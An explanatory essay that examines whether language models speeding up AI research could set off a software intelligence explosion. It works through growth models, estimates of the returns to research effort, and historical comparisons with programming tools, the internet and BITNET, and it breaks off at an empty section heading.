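# Will language models that speed up AI research cause a software intelligence explosion? The argument, the comparison with the internet, and the evidence

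## What is a software intelligence explosion, and what is claimed about language models?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes those systems better at improving it again, and progress accelerates without additional computing power. Whether one could happen has become a practical question because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code, and the companies that build them now use them to write much of the code for their successors.

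Calculators, search engines, better programming languages and the internet also made programmers and researchers more productive, but none of them started a runaway loop. Sceptics ask why language models should be any different.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government and universities. Most participants expected AI to do a growing share of the work of building AI. The group disagreed about whether progress would then accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that an explosion is possible.

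### Where AI progress comes from

AI models get better partly because developers use more compute, the computing power used for training, running and experimenting on them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings on AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent $433 million in all of 2023.

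The rest is software progress: improvement from better algorithms, training methods, data and surrounding programs, on the same chips. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, measures it by the compute it saves:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a new training method reaches last year's result with a third of the compute, an efficiency gain of 3×. A laboratory that applies the method on its old chips gets a model that would otherwise have taken three times the compute. If it also triples its compute, it gets the equivalent of nine times. Ho's best guess is that software progress runs at about 10× a year, so the compute required for a fixed level of capability falls by 90 per cent each year. The 80 per cent interval is 2× to 50×, mainly because good data are scarce. Outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model, and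 benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress over many years.

Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, an area where existing models already help to make new ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. But developers had to train BERT first, and reproducing an existing capability with less compute is not quite the same as creating a new one.

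The word "software" refers to the version of the argument that needs no new hardware. A feedback loop that relied on better chips would have to wait for factories to make them, but one that relied on better algorithms and data could, in principle, run on existing computers.

### What an AI researcher does in a week

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, involves much besides programming. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Both also read others' work and explain their own.

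A hypothetical week shows how the parts of AI research fit together. On Monday a researcher suspects that removing repetitive web pages from the training data would help. On Tuesday she writes code to filter the data and to train two small models, one with the filter and one without. While the models train, until Thursday, she reads, checks for failures and prepares another test. On Friday she compares the two models, finds a difference too small to trust, and has to decide whether to ask for a larger, more expensive run.

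A coding assistant reduces the time a researcher spends writing code, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results and may or may not help with the judgement that follows. According to Toner and colleagues, engineering tasks, especially coding, are among those where AI has so far appeared most valuable, although it is already used for other work. One employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during training, which is far more than he could have built alone.

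### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that "AI is speeding up AI" may have any of the following in mind:

- (a) AI makes AI researchers faster.
- (b) This brings forward human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people.
- (c) It starts a loop that speeds itself up.

Speeding up researchers does not guarantee that better models arrive earlier. Suppose the assistant cuts the researcher's programming on Tuesday to an hour, but the laboratory's computers are already fully booked with worthwhile experiments. Her next test waits in the queue, and the models improve at much the same rate as before. In this laboratory, claim (a) holds, but (b) and (c) fail.

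Human-level AI could also arrive earlier without a loop. If it is ten years away at the pace people would manage unaided, and a new tool permanently raises that pace by a quarter, it will arrive in eight years, with as much progress in the eighth year as in the first. A loop requires each improvement in AI to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

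A study in which programmers finish their work in half the time is direct evidence about (a). Predicting a date from that result requires further assumptions about compute and about everything researchers do apart from programming, and predicting an explosion requires still more assumptions.

### Three measures of speed

Readers can also confuse faster coding with faster AI progress. A company's report that its engineers code several times faster does not necessarily mean that AI itself is improving several times faster. Three quantities need separate names, and a worked example from Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, shows how much they can differ.

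| Measure | What it counts | Value in Kwa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed-up | How many times faster a given task, such as writing a piece of code, goes with AI than without | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more useful research a person produces with AI than without | about 2.8 |
| Overall speed-up | How many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would have without AI's help | about 1.8 |

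The case starts from Anthropic's report that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code as in 2021–2024. If they still spend the same share of their time on code, each hour of coding now yields eight times as much. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI gives no help with the other half. A standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work then gives a researcher uplift of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.83. But research also requires compute, which AI assistance does not increase. Using a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises 2.83 to the power 0.55 to get an overall speed-up of 1.77.

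These are one researcher's modelling choices, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with them. The starting figure is also open to doubt, since AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. The order of the three numbers is easier to defend. METR (2026), in a survey of how people use AI at work, distinguishes speed from value and judges that measures of speed probably overstate value. One reason is that people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, including tasks that were not worth doing before. Measures of speed can also understate value, because they miss cases in which AI makes a more valuable project possible for the first time.

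### How the argument developed

The argument is much older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats as the source of the later idea of a "singularity". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good also guessed that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's language models are artificial neural networks.

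Good's argument is brief and depends mostly on its last step, from machines that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion. Such machines might need one year for the first improvement, two for the second and four for the third, so that progress continued but kept slowing. Good's famous passage gives no reason to rule this out. It also assumes that the process begins only once a machine surpasses people at everything, a requirement that later writers mostly dropped.

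Discussions of the explosion had come to centre on a single AI agent that rewrites itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) moved furthest from that picture. Drexler pointed out that AI R&D is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of them requires a machine that can do everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. The whole system of people and tools then improves, with room for "ongoing involvement of human developers in any role", though Drexler expected people to move over time from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results. Drexler also argued that if any given set of human tasks can be automated, so can all the tasks of AI R&D, and that the feedback should tighten as more of them are automated. This leaves open how long the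 last few tasks would take to automate, and how much they would slow everything else in the meantime.

Three years later, in spring 2022, the LessWrong forum post *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* applied the idea to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool programmers were already using that suggests the next lines of a program. The post proposed dating the start of the process from the first meaningful case of "AI Helping Humans with AI". One test was whether a model, given a problem with a network design, could point to a trick in the research literature that solves such problems more than half the time. Progress might then build up over months or years, with people involved throughout, and possibly inside one company that kept its best tools to itself.

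The post estimates that if Copilot correctly completes 1 per cent of the lines that engineers write, they become about 1.01 times as productive. They then build the next Copilot 1.01 times as fast, it completes more lines, and so on. A multiplier of 1.01 saves about a week on a two-year project. According to the post, even this estimate is generous, because the tool would complete the easiest lines first and much machine-learning work doesn't involve writing code.

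A reader identified the weak point, which is that the loop speeds up only if the next version takes less than 1.01 times as much effort to develop as the last. In most programming, each further gain takes more effort. If the next Copilot takes 5 per cent more, a 1 per cent boost leaves its builders slower than they were. Someone replied in defence of the post that a better tool attracts more users, who supply more data, and that success draws more researchers into the field. Both may well be true and would help explain why a popular product improves, but they don't show that the 1 per cent boost is enough to offset the extra effort each version takes.

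In July 2022, Woodside's *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* listed cases going back to 2016, including neural networks that search for better network designs, cut the cost of cooling data centres or help design the chips on which other networks run. The post opened with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here". Readers disagreed about what the list proves. One argued that self-improvement without a surge counts against theories of a fast explosion, because theories of gradual growth had predicted exactly that. Another replied that no theory of a fast explosion had predicted a surge from gains this small. The second argument seems stronger, because both camps expected small early gains. The gains therefore support claim (a) but provide very little evidence for or against (c).

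Ajeya Cotra's essay *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), written for the blog Planned Obsolescence, is the clearest short statement of the argument as applied to language models. Cotra thought Good's picture, in which people do all the research until a superior machine takes over, was too all-or-nothing. In her version, researchers hand a small part of their work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can take on harder tasks, so researchers hand over more, and the generation after that is easier still to build. If this continues without hitting a fundamental obstacle, AI ends up doing all of the research. Cotra guessed that AI would make human workers obsolete less than a year after that.

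Her essay also treats claim (b) separately, arguing that anyone who had estimated the date of a milestone by imagining only human researchers should move the estimate earlier, whether or not an explosion follows. The evidence at the time was thin, as Cotra acknowledged when she asked for more systematic data. It consisted of reports from a few researchers that the models made them more productive, including one who put off coding tasks for six hours while ChatGPT was down.

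By September 2026, some leading AI researchers supported the argument. Alan Chan and many co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that only some thousands of people do frontier AI research, whereas a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Better systems would then enlarge this workforce again.

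The Copilot post had predicted that long programs would be an obstacle, because errors pile up as a program grows. But in September 2026, according to GovAI, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete R&D tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic reported in August that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The share of work delegated rose steeply, but it doesn't measure researcher uplift or an overall speed-up, because a laboratory could delegate a quarter of its tasks and still spend most of the week waiting for the same training runs.

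## When does a speed-up feed on itself?

Whether progress accelerates depends on the balance that the Copilot post's critic pointed to, between faster builders and harder improvements.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

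Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. Two copies finish the second doubling in a month and a half, four copies finish the third in about five weeks, and in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

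### The growth model

Economists have a formula for this trade-off. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general, and most analyses of a software intelligence explosion use some version of it:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. Its growth rate is proportional, so A doubles at regular intervals when the rate is constant. R is research effort, which can come from people or AI systems, and c is a constant that sets the units.

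The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling their number makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the progress from a given amount of effort by about 29 per cent.

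So if research effort stays constant, growth slows down. For growth to stay steady, effort has to keep rising, with A growing λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Over a long period of steady growth, r equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2.

### From a one-off tool to full automation

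Suppose a new tool doubles every researcher's output, once and permanently, while the number of researchers keeps growing as before. With the values above, software progress at first runs about 1.5 times as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back towards its old rate. It reaches that rate when the tool has raised A^β by the same factor as R^λ. A is then 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as high as it would have been without the tool. In general, a tool that multiplies research effort by m eventually multiplies A by m^r, compared with its level without the tool.

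If software efficiency was tripling every year, which is towards the low end of Ho's range, a factor of 2.3 is a lead of about nine months. One year after the tool arrives, growth is only about 24 per cent above its old rate. Later milestones come up to nine months earlier, and the tool has no further effect. To raise the pace permanently by a quarter, as in the earlier ten-year example, a tool would have to keep improving or work in a field where ideas never got harder to find.

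Full automation is different because research effort then depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate increases as A rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant. The table shows one example with r above 1 and one with r below 1. In both, the first doubling takes six months.

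| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.07 times |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.7 years | 7 years |

At a constant six months each, ten doublings would take five years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The laboratory in the left-hand column satisfies the condition for an explosion, yet it reaches that efficiency only about fifteen months sooner. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but it may accelerate gradually. How sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β, and on how fast progress is when the feedback loop closes.

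Even if the loop eventually fizzles out, progress could be very fast at first, because full automation would also bring a one-off boost. In GovAI's September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models produce. On one benchmark of AI R&D, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the review allows for the estimate being ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Forethought guesses that so many extra researchers might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, even an r of 0.7 would give a roughly thirtyfold gain in just under a year, with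 each doubling taking longer than the last.

Between a fixed tool and full automation, research effort rises with software efficiency but by a smaller proportion. In the model, R is proportional to A^φ, where φ (phi) is the feedback strength, which is near 0 for a fixed tool and 1 if AI does all the research. At φ = 0.5, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 41 per cent. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φλ−β), so progress accelerates by itself only if φ × r is above 1. The feedback strength therefore has to exceed 0.83 if r is 1.2, or 0.5 if r is 2.

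Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the human part of research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − φr). With r = 1.2 and φ = 0.3, that makes growth nearly 1.6 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but the growth rate does not rise without limit. A lasting increase in the pace of AI progress is therefore not enough to show that an explosion has begun.

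φ can also change over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a loop can cross the threshold and then fall back below it, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that step to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. The spurt then ends unless AI starts to improve the other step too.

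### Does the curve really go vertical?

When φ × r is above 1, the formula makes A infinite at a definite date, which is one origin of the word "singularity". Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that A's rise to infinity is partly a result of using a formula in which growth depends on a power of A.

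Other formulas accelerate without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same amount with every doubling, so that successive doublings take roughly six months, three months, two months and one and a half months. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential. But the doubling times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. In the power formula, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and those times add up to a finite total.

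Ord also points to the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop. Progress can only go vertical if this time shrinks towards zero. If every new system needs some minimum period of training, that can't happen, however large each improvement is. Progress could still be fast enough to matter, but any date read off the vertical part of the curve is hard to take seriously.

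When A measures efficiency, the loop produces more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones, and Ord suggests calling this a "labour explosion". He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How high are the returns to research effort?

Even full automation leads to acceleration only if r is above 1, which is why much of the argument has been about its value. In principle, researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

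Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI. Epoch found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It used the number of researchers in the field to measure effort and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. An early, internal Epoch analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

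Forethought first adjusts Epoch's estimates upwards. Those estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and better surrounding programs, as well as methods that let a model think faster. Eth and Davidson reckon that including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. They also argue that the estimates cover savings on old capabilities but not new capabilities, and that including those might double r again. This takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while laboratories were also getting more compute, which let them run more experiments. For a loop on a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

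They conclude that an explosion after full automation is reasonably likely, but that nobody can be confident either way. That seems a fair description of a range that includes 1. The adjustments are judgements, though, and any one of them is large enough to move the central estimate across 1.

Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

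Papers are a poor measure of what goes on inside an AI company, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method based on OpenAI. They estimated that its compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, its staff by about 2.3, and software efficiency by about 3. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. If compute stops growing while the number of AI researchers rises, their simplest correction cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

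With both methods, it is hard to decide whose work to count. Language models commonly use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research, which the company also uses. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside the laboratories, so including it might well raise r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

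They also doubt that the formula applies. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation might multiply that number by thousands. Taken literally, the formula then predicts enormous progress almost at once. But in practice, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

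Chan and colleagues read this evidence as more favourable to an explosion. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent one, but acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simple. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields, they get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

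This result is far more dramatic than the one in the table, although an r of 1.39 is not much higher than 1.2. The high λ accounts for most of the difference. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, the same tenfold acceleration takes about three years. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the model limits λ to 1, on the grounds that researchers get in each other's way. A value above 1 may mean that the calculation credits researchers with progress that came from something else growing at the same time, most obviously compute. Chan and colleagues give this problem as a reason the true r could be lower.

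They also point out that all the AI estimates measure the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the efficiency of running a finished model. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. The estimates may also understate the returns, because a modest improvement in ability could be worth more than many extra copies if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one.

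### Harder ideas and larger computers

Some sceptics think the history of research counts against an explosion, regardless of the estimates for AI software. Their main evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. The philosopher David Thorstad relies on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, with capacity doubling about every two years, only because the industry added more labour and capital. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the fish in the shallows first. He gives similar examples from medicine and farming. In the twenty years to 1991, rich countries raised their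 spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

These findings are strong evidence that β is above zero, but every model described here already assumes that. The semiconductor case shows why a positive β doesn't settle whether a speed-up feeds on itself. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5, despite the collapse in research productivity. Forethought cites similar estimates, of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips. Chips had no runaway loop because the feedback strength was low, not because ideas ran out too quickly. However, semiconductor firms were adding capital as well as people, and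 a software-only loop adds only researchers, so the comparable r for software would be lower.

Thorstad also objects that an explosion requires r to stay high while AI improves by several orders of magnitude, and trends often break long before that. A well-known 1960 model of world population followed the same kind of curve as the explosion models and gave an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and current projections have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that claims this extraordinary need much better evidence than their defenders have produced.

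Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall eventually, and that it reaches zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do. They see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability. The first systems that can automate AI R&D will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that large savings are possible. This is a good argument that there is room for further progress, but it is little help in estimating how fast r would fall. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster only after another eight or nine doublings, a gain of about 360-fold. No estimate based on a decade of image recognition can show that r would stay high enough for that long. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies most strongly to predictions of machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and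 less to the narrower claim that a few years of progress might happen in one year.

A more specific worry is that software progress may depend on the size of the computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the efficiency of the main training run improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 times a year for small ones. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

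If this is right, some of what looks like better software is a benefit of bigger computers, where the same idea yields a larger gain. A loop on fixed hardware would not get that benefit. The effect on r could be large, because r is proportional to the measured growth of software efficiency. Using growth of 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5 would lower an estimate of r from 1.4 to about 0.6. That reduction may be too large, since a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would still have very large computers and might have many ideas left to try at that size. Still, the benefit from bigger computers is probably the most serious reason to doubt estimates of r, because it affects every one based on years when compute was growing quickly.

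### How strong is the loop now?

The historical estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is the same as φ × r above 1, but they split the feedback strength into how much software improvements raise AI capabilities and how much gains in capabilities raise research effort.

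The paper measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a rise of roughly 6.5 points, and the paper assumes that multiplying software efficiency by the same amount has the same effect. It sets r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year. With these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent.

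To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in a later survey Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which puts φ × r at just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very probably too high, and people's work is only one part of research effort. But they also think the gain per point is rising.

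The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is less certain than it sounds. Ho's newer best guess is that software efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, rather than 3. With the same growth in research effort, that would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would bring r back down. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the effect of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

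Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which in the terms used here would put φ × r between 0.1 and 0.2. Eth and Davidson's range for a fully automated laboratory with fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2.

Part of this gap comes from the feedback strength, φ. Naam starts from current data, while Eth and Davidson set φ at 1 because they ask what would happen once AI does all the work. With an r of 1 and the ECI figures above, Naam's result would mean that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, or a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points instead of fourfold. A gain that small is not implausible. If research effort has risen by 1.8 times, as the overall speed-up does in Kwa's worked example, the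 gain is a little under 4 per cent a point and the loop is about four times too weak. A low φ today is also compatible with what Eth and Davidson say about full automation.

The disagreement over r, the other input, is harder to reconcile. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause an explosion. If the loop were still 5 to 10 times too weak with φ at 1, r would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. None of the historical estimates is that low. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are between about 0.3 and 0.6, even after their correction for fixed compute. Those values are still below 1, so Naam could be overestimating the shortfall and still be right that there would be no explosion.

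## Why did the internet and earlier programming tools not set off such a loop?

Programmers have used their own products to work faster since the 1950s, without any runaway growth. For the internet, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. The internet made programmers much faster. It gave them searchable documentation, code to reuse and sites where strangers answer their questions.
2. Programmers build the internet, so anything that speeds them up also speeds up improvements to the internet.
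3. After more than thirty years, this loop has not produced runaway growth.
4. A language model that writes code is another tool that makes programmers faster and that programmers improve.
5. So nobody should expect language models to cause runaway growth, unless they differ from the internet in a way that matters to the loop.

The last clause strengthens the argument because the two technologies no longer have to be alike in every respect. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to name a difference and show that it is large enough.

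The forum versions mostly use other tools as the example. A commenter on *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a 2022 LessWrong post, claimed that the benefits of AI compound, for instance when people use Copilot to write the next Copilot. But people also use compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, to write the next compiler. A reader of *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* asked why the claim that a better Copilot attracts more data and researchers wouldn't apply to compilers too. The reply was that compilers don't learn from data, and that extra compute does little to improve them. This difference may explain why Copilot would improve faster than a compiler, but not why it would improve fast enough to sustain a loop.

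The objection is older than language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long blog debate, later collected as a book. Yudkowsky attributed to a commenter, Tim Tyler, the view that Moore's law was already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. Tyler disowned the wording but accepted the idea. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding credits a similar point to a 2010 piece by Ramez Naam, who argued that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation.

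### What earlier tools achieved

High-level programming languages probably brought the biggest gain. Before them, programmers plugged in wires, then entered binary numbers, then wrote assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual instructions. FORTRAN appeared in 1957, followed in 1959 by COBOL, an attempt to make programming as simple as writing English. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, these languages looked as radical then as programming with generative AI does today.

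Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing, which let programmers work with a computer interactively instead of waiting for it to process a batch of jobs, brought a smaller gain. Unix, which made it easy to combine small programs, also seemed to have multiplied productivity. These gains are the impressions of experienced people rather than measurements, but they are large, and they did not set off a loop.

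To explain why such gains run out, Brooks separated the essential difficulty of software, which is working out what a program should do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental difficulties caused by clumsy tools. A tool can remove an accidental difficulty only once. If high-level languages made programmers five times as productive by removing accidental work, that work must have taken up at least four-fifths of their time, leaving at most a fifth for later tools to improve. Brooks therefore expected less from each new language than from the first move away from machine code. Time-sharing made computers respond faster, but further speedups stop helping once delays fall below about a tenth of a second, because people don't notice shorter ones.

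The evidence on computer networks is better because universities joined them at different times, so researchers can compare scientists at campuses that had joined with scientists at campuses that had not. BITNET, an early academic network for email and files, began in 1981 with the City University of New York and Yale.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions over 25 years. They recorded when each campus joined BITNET and when it registered an internet domain name, a sign that it had moved from BITNET to the internet. They found no significant effect on the average scientist's output, but some groups published more. The table shows the change in papers published per year.

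| Group | After joining BITNET | After registering a domain name |
|---|---|---|
| All scientists | no significant change | no significant change |
| Women | +13% | +9% |
| Scientists 9–14 years past their PhD | about +16% | about +16% |
| Staff of universities ranked 26–50 | +17% | +15% |
| Staff of universities outside the top 50 | +6% | no significant change |
| Staff of the top 25 universities | no gain | no gain |

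The result for the average scientist is uncertain. A version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covered 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and found that BITNET raised productivity. But no group in the table had a productivity gain of as much as 20%.

Networks had a clearer effect on who worked with whom. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. It compared the number of joint papers by each pair of universities before and after both had joined BITNET. Collaboration between universities rose by about 40 per cent on average, and middle-ranked universities working with top-ranked ones nearby benefited most. Because the study covers a fixed set of journals, it measures a shift towards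 joint papers, not a rise in total research.

*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* reports that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams, but that corporate inventors without university connections did not patent substantially more.

BITNET seems to have done more to bring people into research than to speed up leading researchers. At the top 25 universities, the gain was in the quality of papers, which appeared in journals with an 11 per cent higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. AI progress depends heavily on a few leading companies, so a tool that mostly helps everyone else catch up might do little to speed up progress at the frontier.

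But BITNET was a much weaker tool than the modern internet, with no web pages or search engines, and its effect on life scientists may differ from the internet's effect on programmers. Search, open-source code and question-and-answer sites spread quickly to programmers almost everywhere, so it is hard to find a comparison group to isolate their effect.

Data for the whole economy provide a cruder test. In official US statistics, output per hour of work grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Growth rose to about 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, as businesses bought computers and went online, then fell back to about 1.3 per cent over the following decade. After ten years of faster growth, output per hour was about 14 per cent above the old trend. Not all of that gain came from the internet, and programmers are a small part of the economy, but the pattern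 matches the growth model's prediction for a one-off tool.

### Using computers and running on them

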